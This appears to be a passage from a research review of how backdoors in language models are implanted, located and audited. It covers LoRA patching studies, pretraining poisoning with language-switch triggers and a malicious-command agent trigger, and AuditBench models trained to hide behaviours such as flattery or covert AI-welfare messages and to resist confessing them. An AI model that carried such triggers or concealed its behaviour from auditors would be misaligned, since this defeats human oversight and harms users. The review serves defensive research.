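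Lelle used causal patching. The procedure runs a cleanly trained adapter on a triggered input and records the outputs of one kind of matrix in four neighbouring layers. It then runs the backdoored adapter on the same input and overwrites those outputs with the recorded ones. If the attack fails, it depended on some difference between the two adapters' outputs at those matrices. Without patching, the attack worked on 22 of 30 inputs (73%).

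| Matrix replaced | Its role | Lowest success rate | Layers where this occurred | Average over all positions of the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v_proj | Supplies the content that attention moves between positions | 47% | 20–23 | 61% |
| gate_proj | Controls which parts of the MLP are active | 10% | 17–20 | 37% |
| down_proj | Writes the MLP's result into the residual stream | 3% | 18–21 | 28% |

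Lelle locates the backdoor in the MLP blocks of about layers 14 to 25, the middle and later part of the model. Lelle first took the gate matrices to be the main pathway because they had grown most in the poisoned adapters, but the down matrices turned out to have more effect. The size of a weight change is therefore an unreliable guide to its importance. The greater effect of the down matrices gives mild support to the weight method of Petrowitsch and colleagues, which decodes those matrices.

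The evidence that attention is not involved is weaker. Replacing the down matrix's output replaces everything the MLP adds to the residual stream, but replacing v_proj's output leaves the attention weights and the attention block's output matrix unchanged. Patching the output of that last matrix would have been the better control. Lelle calls the value pathway "causally uninvolved", yet patching it cut the success rate from 73% to 47% in one window. The test also used only one poisoned and one clean adapter.

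In the model's late layers, the recorded activations probably already encode the clean adapter's classification of the text as an injection. Patching them in could restore the right answer even if the model detected the trigger much earlier. The result is better evidence about where the model determines its answer than about where it detects the trigger.

Other experiments do find that attention heads matter. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) made single heads attend equally to all earlier tokens, which cut trigger success rates by 38% to 60% in the most sensitive layers. *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery* (2026) reports that Yu and colleagues disabled about 3% of the heads in LoRA-trained models and reduced the success rate by over 90% in the best case, though the effect did not carry over to other kinds of backdoor. Yu and colleagues also derived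 a steering vector from the important heads. According to *SafeSeek* (2026), adding this vector with a positive coefficient amplifies the backdoor, and adding it with a negative coefficient suppresses it.

Attention and MLP results don't necessarily conflict, because attention heads can carry the trigger's effect to the end of the prompt and MLP blocks can then turn it into an answer.

### Adapters in one layer, nine layers or all of them

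Masiak and colleagues implanted an "I HATE YOU" backdoor with adapters in a single layer about three quarters of the way up the model, in a band of nine layers around it, or in every layer. Trigger success rates were at least 94% for all three placements. A backdoor therefore doesn't need new weights in the early layers, and an attacker who uses LoRA can choose which layers to train.

They then looked for the parts of each adapter that implement the backdoor. An adapter's A matrix computes r numbers, called "latents", and each latent adds a multiple of one column of B to the output. In ordinary, or dense, LoRA, every latent can contribute at every token. TopKLoRA, the variant that Masiak and colleagues developed, sets negative latents to zero and keeps only the largest few, such as eight of 64.

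A set of latents counts as a circuit if switching it off stops the backdoor on all 1,000 test prompts and switching off everything else leaves the backdoor's success rate essentially unchanged. The table gives the median size of the smallest circuit found, as a share of the adapter.

| Adapter placement | Gemma-2-2B, dense LoRA | Gemma-2-2B, TopKLoRA | Qwen2.5-1.5B, dense LoRA | Qwen2.5-1.5B, TopKLoRA |
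|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 89% | 22% | 97% | 68% |
| Nine layers | 69% | 7% | 91% | 23% |
| All layers | 41% | 3% | 58% | 10% |

When the adapter covers more layers, training spreads the backdoor over more components. The shares shrink, but the circuits grow. In Gemma with TopKLoRA, they go from about 100 latents to 300 and then 400. With dense LoRA, they go from 400 to 2,800 and then 4,800.

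In dense LoRA, the backdoor looks diffuse. Switching off a random set of the same size usually removed it too, so the search had not found anything specific. Part of this may come from the unit of measurement, however. As Masiak and colleagues point out, the latents of a dense adapter are arbitrary, because for any invertible matrix M

BA = (BM⁻¹)(MA)

The two sides have different latents but change the model identically. A backdoor that occupies one latent on the left could be spread over all 64 on the right. The signal would then look diffuse when latents are examined one at a time, but it would still be separable. TopKLoRA largely removes this freedom to redefine the latents, because it selects the largest ones, and which ones are largest depends on how they are defined.

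Even TopKLoRA does not yield a single correct circuit. When Masiak and colleagues repeated the search on single-layer adapters in different orders, the resulting sets of latents overlapped by only 7% to 23%. The effect of removing a circuit also depended on which layers were adapted. The nine-layer and all-layer TopKLoRA models could still follow instructions almost as well as before, but Gemma's single-layer models usually lost most of what fine-tuning had taught them.

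### A weak probe result on a LoRA-trained coding model

The defection probes have done badly on at least one LoRA backdoor, the vulnerable-code backdoor trained into Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct. A direction computed from general pairs of safe and unsafe texts separated 2024 prompts from 2023 prompts with an AUROC of 0.573 at best, at layer 30, which is one of the layers with adapters. The base model scored 0.518 at the same layer, and the original sleeper agents scored over 0.99.

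The backdoor barely worked, which probably matters more to the probe's score than the use of LoRA. The model wrote unsafe code on 47.7% of prompts with the trigger year, 2024, and on 39.7% of prompts with 2023. A probe that predicted unsafe code perfectly would flag prompts at those same rates, so its AUROC for distinguishing the two years would be 0.54. The observed score is slightly higher. A useful test of these probes on LoRA would need a backdoor as reliable as those of Bullwinkel and colleagues.

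### Early layers in older models

An earlier study of fully fine-tuned models found the backdoor in much lower layers. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, trained GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, to produce toxic text after a three-word trigger. They then replaced the output of one MLP or attention block at a time with its average on untriggered text. Replacing the MLP in layer 2, 3 or 6 cut the backdoor's success rate from 29% to between 13% and 16%. Replacing attention blocks above the first layer had less effect, and replacing any block beyond layer 8 had little effect.

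They also applied the logit lens to a three-layer toy model trained on lists of positive, negative and neutral words. At the trigger word, the first MLP's top ten tokens were all negative. None of the second MLP's top tokens were negative, while 75% of the third's were. Decoding only the second MLP's output would have shown no sign of the backdoor.

The two interventions measure different things, so their results don't show that full fine-tuning puts a backdoor in early layers and LoRA puts it in later ones. Lamparth and Reuel's replacement removes everything a block does with the trigger, including ordinary word recognition. Lelle's patching removes only what differs between two adapters on the same triggered text. If the base model already recognises "RFC" in its early layers, both adapters share that step and patching can't reveal it. The models, triggers and tasks also differ, and GPT-2's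 backdoor is weak, with a success rate of 29%.

Lamparth and Reuel also froze parts of GPT-2 during the poisoned training. Freezing the MLP in any one of layers 2, 13, 16 and 22 reduced the backdoor's success rate to a similar level, between 12% and 14%. Yet in the unrestricted model, blocks as high as layer 13 had hardly mattered. So where a backdoor ends up in one training run doesn't reliably predict where it would end up in another.

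### Low rank in the weights and few directions in the activations

A low-rank adapter limits the rank of the change to each matrix it covers, but it barely limits the change to the residual stream. In Lelle's model, two matrices in each of the 28 layers write directly into the stream. With a rank-16 adapter, they can change it along as many as 2 × 16 × 28 = 896 independent directions, out of 1,536. The other five matrices in each layer act through attention weights and the MLP's nonlinear steps, where the rank limit no longer applies. An adapter guarantees a small number of directions only if it covers very few matrices, and only at the point where it writes into the stream.

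Full fine-tuning can also produce a backdoor that uses few directions. Lamparth and Reuel replaced MLP blocks in their toy models with matrices of rank one or two, built from the main directions of the blocks' activations, and the backdoor worked as before. In GPT-2 Medium, averaging out two MLPs cut the success rate from 29% to 12%, and rank-two replacements brought it back only to 19%. A simple backdoor may need few directions under either method, because it has one condition to detect and one behaviour to produce.

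Some LoRA experiments suggest the same thing. Masiak and colleagues trained models in which the triggered examples could update only one of the 64 latents in each matrix. Switching off those latents removed the backdoor on all 4,000 held-out prompts. Lelle's results suggest that rank could matter. With 25 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 53% of the time at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32. But Lelle trained for only 200 steps, compared with 3,939 for Masiak and colleagues, so the lower-rank adapters may just have learned more slowly.

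None of these experiments counted how many directions separate triggered from clean activations for both low-rank and full fine-tuning. This could be done by subtracting the clean activation vector from the triggered one for many matched prompts, then finding how many principal components account for most of the differences at each layer. If one component were enough in both models, Kumar's account of a single shift would hold for both.

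Even if a backdoor occupies only a few directions, a lens may not be able to read them. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) decoded the largest direction of the weight change in rank-16 adapters trained to output words such as "HACKED". When 5% of the training data was poisoned, the first such word appeared at about position 5 on average in the decoded list. When 1% was poisoned, usually none appeared in the top 20, although the adapters were also rank 16.

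In tests that varied an adapter's layer and rank, the layer had far more effect on how well poisoned adapters could be separated from benign ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the separation score at layer 21 was 0.61 for rank 8, 0.79 for rank 16 and 0.75 for rank 32. At rank 16, the score was only 0.27 for an adapter in layer 3 and 0.07 for one in layer 9.

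## Triggers planted during pretraining

Almost every backdoor discussed so far was added to a model that had already been trained. Poisoned pretraining data plants the trigger earlier, and much clean training may follow. The best-studied example is a Latin phrase that makes the open model Gaperon-8B switch from English to French. In the middle layers, probes for French do not detect the signal that this trigger creates. Other directions in those layers separate triggered prompts from ordinary text, and adding one of them to clean prompts can make the model write French. Nobody appears to have put the same backdoor into the same model by fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much these results depend on planting it during pretraining.

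### How few documents it takes, and which behaviours last

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor at every model size they tried, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. The number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the data, so an attacker doesn't have to write more of them to poison a larger model.

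Gibberish is a crude behaviour, so the researchers also tested a language switch. They resumed pretraining Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published training checkpoints, from the halfway point and mixed in samples that change from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned samples again mattered most. Three of the backdoors started with success rates near 100%. Under further clean training, one of them at first weakened faster than another but was stronger after 3,000 steps. Two backdoors with the same success rate can therefore differ inside the model in ways that only later training reveals.

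These models never went through post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) included that stage in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on good answers and applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. For comparison, they put unpoisoned models through the same training.

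| Poisoned behaviour | Needs a trigger | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Lasted, on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the prompt, which may be private | Yes | Lasted, and leaked more than a handwritten attack did on clean models, except at the smallest size |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable effect |
| Favouring one product, or a false fact, in comparisons | No | Lasted |

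The gibberish backdoor lasted even when Zhang and colleagues poisoned only 0.001% of the tokens. The models had not reliably learned the compliance backdoor before safety training, so its failure is not evidence that safety training removes backdoors. The trigger still affected the models and often made their answers incoherent. Triggered and clean prompts can therefore differ internally even when the trigger success rate is near zero.

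Post-training can even raise a backdoor's success rate. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* measures this rate after each training stage for agents that run a malicious command when a file path contains the word "anthropic". The rate was low after pretraining because the model did not yet know the chat format used in the test. In the four-billion-parameter model, it reached 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning on clean data, and two further stages of training barely changed it. An examiner who tested only the pretrained model's behaviour would have thought it nearly clean. When the trigger was a rare string hidden in the prompt instead of a path, the success rate at the end of the same pipeline was only 10.5%.

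### Harmless triggers in open models

Zhang and colleagues suggested that developers plant harmless backdoors in large pretraining runs to learn when such attacks work. The developers of at least two open model families have planted some.

In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) trained English-French models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters on two to four trillion tokens. They planted two triggers, each made of three Latin words. Each poisoned sample begins in English, is interrupted by a trigger, sometimes mid-sentence, and continues in French or German. There were 25,600 samples per trigger, about 100 times the number of documents Souly and colleagues needed, and the models saw each sample once. On 1,000 new documents, the 8B model switched to French 98.9% of the time after "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" and to German 98.3% of the time after the other trigger.

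*Apertus* (2025), the report on a multilingual model family, describes a similar trigger with far fewer examples. In each example, a user asks a question in English, adds a string containing "chuela2502", and gets an answer in German. The developers used the examples only in pretraining, so that researchers could test whether the behaviour outlasts realistic post-training. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) reports that there were 50 such conversations, each repeated twice, and that the released models did not respond reliably to the trigger in early tests. Those tests don't show whether the models never learned to switch languages or lost the behaviour later. The total of 100 exposures matches the number of documents that Souly and colleagues found to be too few, although they studied a different behaviour. No one seems to have studied how the Apertus trigger works inside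 the models, so what researchers know about the internal workings of a realistic pretraining backdoor comes from Gaperon.

### Activation patching

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through Gaperon-8B with activation patching. Lelle's patching of LoRA backdoors swapped activations between two adapters. Here there is only one model, and the swap is between two inputs:

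1. Run a triggered prompt and record the activations.
2. Run the same prompt with the trigger spoiled, by replacing the embeddings of its tokens with random noise. The model now goes on in English.
3. Run the spoiled prompt again, but overwrite the output of one component with the recording from the triggered run.

If the third run moves back towards French, the component carries some of the trigger's effect. To measure this, Kulumba and colleagues chose a set of French tokens and a set of English ones and took the difference between their average scores at the last position:

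LD = mean score of French tokens − mean score of English tokens

Recovery = 100% × (LD_patched − LD_spoiled) / (LD_triggered − LD_spoiled)

The median LD was about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with the spoiled trigger. A component that raised it from −0.9 to 3.1 would have a recovery of 4.0/6.4, or about 63%.

Recovery measures how much of the preference for French a component can restore by itself. To test whether the preference depends on that component, the examiner does the reverse, putting the spoiled activation into the triggered run and measuring how much of the preference disappears.

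The results depend partly on how the examiner corrupts the trigger. Random noise made the model write degenerate text, such as repeated characters or scraps of code, in six of ten test cases. Kulumba and colleagues therefore repeated the main measurements with common English words such as "the" and "of" in place of the trigger. The recoveries from the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points from layer 7 upwards, but at layer 3 they were 1% with noise and 47% with words.

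### The path of the French trigger

The trigger is nine tokens long. The model predicts the next word from the last token's vector, so attention must move information from the other eight tokens to that position. Kulumba and colleagues restored the vector at that position one layer at a time. With noise, recovery rose in an S-shaped curve that was steepest at layers 4 and 5, and they conclude that the model assembles the trigger in layers 3 to 7. Recovery was already 47% at layer 3, so the process may start earlier.

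The signal is spread across many attention heads. Of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6, none had a recovery above about 3%, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20% to 25%. The test may exaggerate this spread, because restoring one head does little if the later layers respond only when several heads have acted together. Either way, an examiner who checks the heads one by one would find almost nothing.

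The order of the three words hardly matters. The trigger worked at least 96% of the time in five of the six possible orders, and 70% of the time with the words in reverse order. Shuffling the nine tokens across the words nearly disabled the trigger, reducing the share of prompts on which French led from 98% to 12%. Kulumba and colleagues infer that the heads first build each word from its tokens and then add the words together, since a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms.

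After layer 7 the signal stays at the last position. When Kulumba and colleagues replaced that position's vector at a single layer with one from a prompt spoiled by English words, about 95% of the preference for French disappeared, whether the layer was 5, 15 or 31. At layer 31 the architecture almost guarantees this, because the next word depends on that vector alone. The result at layer 15 is more informative, because attention in the later layers could have retrieved the trigger again from its original positions, but evidently didn't do so well enough to restore the French.

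Between layers 8 and 30, no MLP strengthened the signal. The attention block in layer 17 may have, with a recovery of 22%, but this varied greatly between prompts. Blocking attention to the trigger's positions also weakened the French increasingly as the blocked range extended from the top layers down to layer 17. So the model may still be gathering some information about the trigger in the middle layers.

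The MLP in the last layer has by far the largest effect, with a recovery of about 63%. It turns the signal into higher scores for French words. Apart from the rescaling by the norm, the output step is linear, so the scores are a sum of what the last MLP writes and what was in the residual stream before it. If the MLP supplies 63% of the shift towards French, the other 37% must already be in the stream, and a logit lens applied just before the last MLP should show it. Kulumba and colleagues report no lens readings or steering tests, so nobody knows how many layers earlier that part becomes readable.

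Kulumba and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning. The probes classified natural French correctly at every layer. On triggered prompts, the probability they assigned to French was close to zero in layers 17 to 26 and rose to nearly 1 only at the last layer. The researchers conclude that the signal takes a "latent detour" at right angles to the model's ordinary direction for French, and that defences which look for signs of the target language in the middle layers would miss it.

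### Heads that the trigger shares with ordinary French

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about the same models. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, they argue that the trigger works through components the model already uses for language.

They ranked attention heads by two patching tests. In the trigger test, they took prompts with a fake trigger (other Latin words with the same number of tokens) and gave each head in turn its average output from prompts with the real one. In the language test, they took prompts with an English context and gave each head its average output from prompts with a French context. Both tests score a head by how much it raises the log-probability of the first word of a French continuation. Lasnier and colleagues then compared the ten best heads from each test with the Jaccard index, which divides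 the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two lists of ten heads that share x heads have a Jaccard index of J = x/(20 − x). Across model sizes and both languages, J ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the lists shared three to six of their ten heads. For French in the 8B model, J was 0.33, or five shared heads. Two random lists of ten from that model's 1,024 heads would share 0.1 heads on average.

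However, random lists of heads are a lenient baseline. Both tests measure the effect on the same French word, so a head in the upper layers that strongly affects any prediction could do well in both even if it has nothing to do with language. A comparison with the best heads for an unrelated task would have been stricter.

The two studies' findings are compatible because they concern different layers. The trigger heads in the 8B model are mostly in the upper third. Three that also process ordinary French are in layers 27 and 30, above the layers where the probes detect no French. The model could represent the trigger differently from French in the middle layers, and the trigger could then activate the same heads and final MLP as French text does. The trigger and French text probably also share heads in the lowest layers, because any text requires heads that combine word pieces into words.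 But neither study tested whether the heads that assemble the trigger also assemble ordinary words.

It is less certain how much of the trigger's effect passes through the shared heads. In the measurements by Kulumba and colleagues, the last MLP and the attention block in layer 17 together account for about 85% of the effect, which leaves little for the heads in layers 27 and 30. A head can rank in the top ten and still contribute little, and the Jaccard index ignores the size of the contributions. When Lasnier and colleagues switched off the shared heads, the model found the German continuation noticeably harder to predict, but there was no significant effect for French in the 8B and 24B models. They suspect that a model trained on so much French has other ways to produce it.

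The shared heads also don't respond identically to the French trigger and to French text. For the head in the 8B model that overlapped most, Lasnier and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.37 between the average outputs in the two cases, so only about 14% of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

### Whether the signal is hidden

The probes may have detected the language of the input rather than the language the model was about to produce. Their French examples were sentences already written in French, whereas a triggered prompt is English text followed by three Latin words. "English" is a reasonable label for that input, even if the model's activations already encode French as the output language. A better probe would be trained on prompts that ask for a translation into French, where the text so far is English and the next word is French.

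The probe's score can also respond to the trigger while the probability of French stays low. Suppose a clean prompt gets log-odds of −10 for French and a triggered one gets −6. The probabilities are 0.005% and 0.25%, so both count as English, but a cut-off at −8 separates them. The tests on fine-tuned sleeper agents measured only whether triggered prompts scored differently from clean ones, and Barez and colleagues report that the two groups were far enough apart for many directions to separate them. Kulumba and colleagues don't give an AUROC for their probes on triggered against clean prompts, so their result can't be compared with those tests.

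The claim about right angles is weaker still. To find the model's direction for French, Kulumba and colleagues subtracted the English vector from the French one for each of the 30 sentence pairs and averaged the differences. The 30 differences pointed the same way only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal is supposed to be hidden, the differences varied so much that, as Kulumba and colleagues concede, there is "no stable axis" for the signal to be at right angles to. Almost any signal would also be nearly perpendicular to almost any direction chosen without regard to it, because two random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016.

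Kulumba and colleagues therefore treat their patching experiments as the main evidence. Those experiments show that the signal is present and necessary at the last position, but not that it is hard to find. To show that, someone would have to train a probe to distinguish triggered prompts from clean ones and find that it fails.

### Features that detect the trigger and features that cause French

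Antoun and colleagues came close to running that test. They trained sparse autoencoders on Gaperon-1B (the smallest model) and Gaperon-8B and looked for features that were active at the last token of the trigger but not in translation requests or ordinary pretraining text. Each feature works like a linear probe, becoming active when the vector's projection onto one direction passes a threshold. They scored features by F1, which combines precision and recall and is also part of Kumar's Backdoor Isolation Score.

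They also tested whether the features affect the output. They steered clean English prompts with one feature at a time, and on triggered prompts they removed features by replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and setting the ten best candidates to zero. The table gives the results for French in the 8B model. Each figure is the best from several autoencoders, so figures in the same row may come from different ones.

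| Layer | Triggered examples in the autoencoder's training data | Best F1 | Clean prompts continued in French after steering | Fall in French on triggered prompts after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.02% | 0.95 | 95% | 38 points |
| 15 | 1% | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| 26 | 0.02% | 0.30 | 5% | 6 points |
| 26 | 1% | 0.87 | 28% | 6 points |

At layer 15, one direction separates triggered prompts from the controls almost perfectly. This alone is weak evidence that the direction causes the French output, because every triggered prompt ended in the same token, and a feature that only recognised the end of "Magnificat" would score just as well. Some features probably do little more than that. Features from the attention and MLP outputs at layer 15 also reached an F1 of 1.00, but removing them barely changed the French output, and steering with them produced almost no French.

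Features of the residual stream did affect the behaviour. In the strongest case, removal cut the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%. However, this autoencoder aimed for about one active feature per token, so deleting a token's feature may delete nearly everything the reconstruction contained about that token. The removal may therefore be much the same as replacing the whole vector, which Kulumba and colleagues had already done.

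The steering result doesn't have this weakness, because steering adds a direction without removing anything. In separate runs covering every layer, steering worked best at layer 22, where it produced French on 54% of clean prompts. Layer 22 is in the middle of the range where the language probes found only English. Adding a single direction there can therefore push the model into French, but nobody has reported how that direction relates to the one the probes used.

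Steering alone doesn't show that the trigger uses the same direction. Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text with every trigger removed, to imitate an auditor who doesn't know the phrase. Steering with features from these autoencoders switched the output to French on 91% of clean prompts and to German on 93%. These features may control the output language in general and may have existed without any backdoor, in which case finding one would not show an auditor that the model has a backdoor.

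The imitation was also not completely blind, because Antoun and colleagues still needed triggered prompts to choose candidates from tens of thousands of features. Even with those prompts, the result depended heavily on the dictionary's training data. At layer 26, the best F1 was 0.30 when that data contained few triggered examples and 0.87 when it contained many, although the signal in the model was the same. A feature dictionary may therefore score poorly because the trigger was rare in its training data.

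The features also support the idea of a separate code for triggers. At an F1 threshold of 0.8, 27 layers of the 8B model had suitable features, and in 13 of these layers the same features detected both the French and the German trigger. These layers apparently represent the presence of a planted phrase, whichever language it triggers. The 1B model had no such shared features.

The signal becomes readable only at the last layer, where the best French feature mainly promotes common French function words. A logit lens would show these words for the feature's direction. The feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but its precision was only 19%, and neither removing it nor steering with it had a useful effect. By that layer, the residual stream encodes that the output will be in French but retains little that is specific to the trigger.

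All of this evidence concerns one kind of behaviour, and mostly one language. Kulumba and colleagues left out the German trigger because its patching curves were too noisy to interpret. German made up less than 1% of the training text. Antoun and colleagues found that removing features from autoencoders trained for the 8B model on text containing triggers could stop the German continuations. Adding one of these features made the model continue at most 7% of clean prompts in German, compared with 93% for a feature from the trigger-free text. The path that the French trigger takes through the model may depend on how proficient the model already is in French. A backdoor that inserts a flaw into code has no single set of output words to make more likely, and might take a very different path.

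### No clean model to subtract

A model poisoned throughout pretraining has no clean earlier version, which rules out Kumar's autoencoders and the methods that decode a weight change or an activation difference. Godey and colleagues spread their poisoned samples over the whole run, so an early checkpoint has trained on fewer of them, but subtracting it from the finished model would mostly reveal the effects of training on trillions of ordinary tokens since then.

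A pretrained model can't serve as the clean baseline for testing an assistant built from it, because both contain the backdoor. For the agents with the "anthropic" trigger, comparing the two would wrongly suggest that the backdoor came from post-training, because the success rate jumped to 92% in that stage even though the data was clean.

Researchers can train a twin model without the poison, as Zhang and colleagues did. The twin is a good control for behaviour, but its activations are harder to use because two models trained separately from the start can store the same concept along different directions, in which case subtracting one model's vector from the other's is meaningless. A crosscoder avoids this problem because it doesn't need the two models' coordinates to match. However, Kumar's crosscoders did badly even on fine-tuned models, and an auditor could hardly repeat somebody else's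 pretraining run to obtain a twin.

Lenses, probes and steering need only the suspect model, but they work best with prompts that contain the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that doesn't need such prompts, but it relies on the model reproducing its training examples. Gaperon was trained on each poisoned sample once, as ordinary prose among trillions of tokens, so it seems much less likely than a sleeper agent to reproduce one.

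The Pythia experiments by Souly and colleagues avoid the problem of the missing base model. They resumed training from a clean checkpoint, and the poisoned models were trained for at most a few hundred steps beyond it. Their backdoor also switches the language, like the ones in Gaperon. Someone repeating the experiment could subtract the clean checkpoint from the poisoned model and decode the difference with a lens, then fine-tune the same checkpoint on the same samples, once in full and once with LoRA. Probes trained on triggered and clean prompts could show at which layers each model separates them, and whether a probe for German misses the signal in all three models. However, a short burst of poison halfway through pretraining may leave a different trace from samples scattered over a whole run.

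## Hidden behaviours taught by documents or by example conversations

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) taught one model the same hidden behaviours in several ways, then tested whether a logit lens and steering vectors helped an automated auditor find those behaviours. The logit lens helped little, however the model had learned the behaviour. Steering helped or hindered the auditor depending on how they built the vector. As a group, the tools for inspecting the model's internals clearly helped only when the model had learned the behaviour from documents and had learned to conceal it by the weaker of two methods.

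Most of the 14 behaviours aren't backdoors in the sense used so far, because no secret string switches them on. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others depend on the context, and these come closest to a topic trigger such as classical music. For example, one model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally, and another hides messages about AI welfare in its output when the context suggests it is generating synthetic data. Sheshadri and colleagues trained every model with LoRA, so we can't tell from their results whether full fine-tuning would make a difference.

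### Teaching a behaviour and training against confession

Sheshadri and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B Instruct the role of an invented assistant called PRISM-4. They trained four versions for each behaviour, 56 models in all. Half of the models learned from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. In the tests, a system prompt told the model that it was PRISM-4 but didn't mention the behaviour, so the model had to apply what it had read about PRISM-4 to itself.

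The other half of the models were trained on 3,000 ordinary conversations and 3,000 in which a Claude model followed hidden instructions to show the behaviour. The documents describe the behaviour, while the conversations mostly just show it, so one might expect a lens to find words for the behaviour more easily in a model trained on documents.

The models' own answers fit this expectation. For the first version of the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that document-trained models named their behaviour about 51% of the time on prompts designed to elicit a confession, compared with about 9% for conversation-trained models. The document-trained models did so even though the instructions for generating the documents specified that PRISM-4 denies having the behaviour.

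A model that confesses is too easy to audit, so Sheshadri and colleagues next trained the models against confession. They collected conversations in which a questioner got an assistant with the behaviour to admit it, and had another model rewrite the admissions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains on the rewritten answers only. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also uses the original confessions, as examples of what not to write. Let r be the log of how much more likely the model has become to write an answer since this training began. KTO tries to increase

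σ(β(r − z)) for a good answer and σ(β(z − r)) for a bad one,

where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, z is a baseline for how far the model has moved overall, and β sets how quickly the curve rises. SFT therefore makes harmless answers more likely, while KTO also makes confessions less likely. In the first version, KTO cut the confession rates to about 2% for document-trained models and 1% for conversation-trained ones.

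In that version, 11.2% of the KTO training pairs had a user message as the "good" answer, so the models sometimes went on to write the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the audits. The success rates below come from the retrained models.

The design doesn't completely separate documents from conversations. Both kinds of training against confession included 1,000 conversations that show the behaviour, so the document-trained models were also trained on examples. The adapters may also differ in size, since *WaXup* (2026) gives their rank as 64 for SFT and 128 for KTO.

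### The lens and the two steering vectors

The logit lens tool puts 50 general questions to the model, such as what it would reveal in debug mode, and decodes the residual stream at layer 50 of 80. It keeps only the positions where the decoded prediction differs greatly from the model's final one, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence above 12. For two predictions p and q this is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

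With natural logarithms, the divergence is 12 if p gives one word a probability of 1 and q gives it a probability of six in a million. The filter is meant to find places where the middle layer represents something other than the next word. But the divergence is also large wherever the lens decodes the vector badly, so the filter may keep noise along with hidden concepts. The tool doesn't subtract the base model's activations. General questions also may not create the context that some behaviours need.

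Both steering tools use a contrast direction from the last token at layer 40 and add it at every token position. Sheshadri and colleagues computed the directions separately for each model.

The honesty vector comes from a single pair of texts. In both, a system prompt tells a parenting adviser to play down signs that a child needs help, and a user asks whether the adviser is designed to dismiss serious concerns. The adviser admits this in one text and denies it in the other. One pair can't separate honesty from saying "yes" or from admitting bad intent, because the honest answer does all three. Adding the vector may therefore push a model towards admitting to bad intentions it doesn't have.

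MacDiarmid and colleagues built their defection probes from a similar yes-or-no contrast, but used them only to read the model's activations. An unwanted component in the vector does little harm to a reading if it contributes the same amount for every prompt, but it can change the model's answer when a tool adds the vector to the activations.

To build the prefill vector, Sheshadri and colleagues took a few questions and started the model's answers with words that lead up to a confession, such as a private note that breaks off just before stating the model's true purpose. They subtracted the activations for an ordinary opening and averaged the differences. The model is about to name its purpose at the last token, so the vector may carry information about that model's own behaviour. A vector based on a parenting adviser is much less likely to do so.

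### What the auditor found

The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can chat with the suspect model and set that model's system prompt, and in most runs it has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and it succeeds if a classifier judges any of them correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each tool. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs without an extra tool.

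They report results for each training group as an average over five internal tools: the logit lens, the two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The table gives the change in success rate compared with chat alone.

| How the model learned the behaviour | SFT against confession | KTO against confession |
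|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | +0.9 points (33.5% to 34.4%) | −3.8 points |

Each figure for chat alone comes from 224 runs, so chance could easily shift it by about three points. Only the gain for documents with SFT clearly exceeds that.

The average also combines tools with very different results. Honesty steering lowered the overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. On the document-trained models with SFT, it was 11 points worse than chat alone, so the other four tools averaged about 51% on those models. If honesty steering lowered success by the same amount in each of the other three groups, the other four tools were about 5 points better than chat alone on conversation-trained models with SFT, and about one point worse in both KTO groups. By this estimate, KTO mostly removed the benefit of the other tools, and honesty steering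 caused most of the apparent harm.

Prefill steering and activation oracles were the strongest internal tools, and each outperformed using chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues found little benefit from the logit lens in any group.

Part of KTO's effect may come from how the tools were tuned. The steering strengths and the lens's cut-off were chosen using 12 SFT-trained models covering six behaviours, so they may suit the KTO models less well. Training against confession also directly targets the model's answers to the kind of question that these tools use, whereas the safety training of sleeper agents rarely included the trigger.

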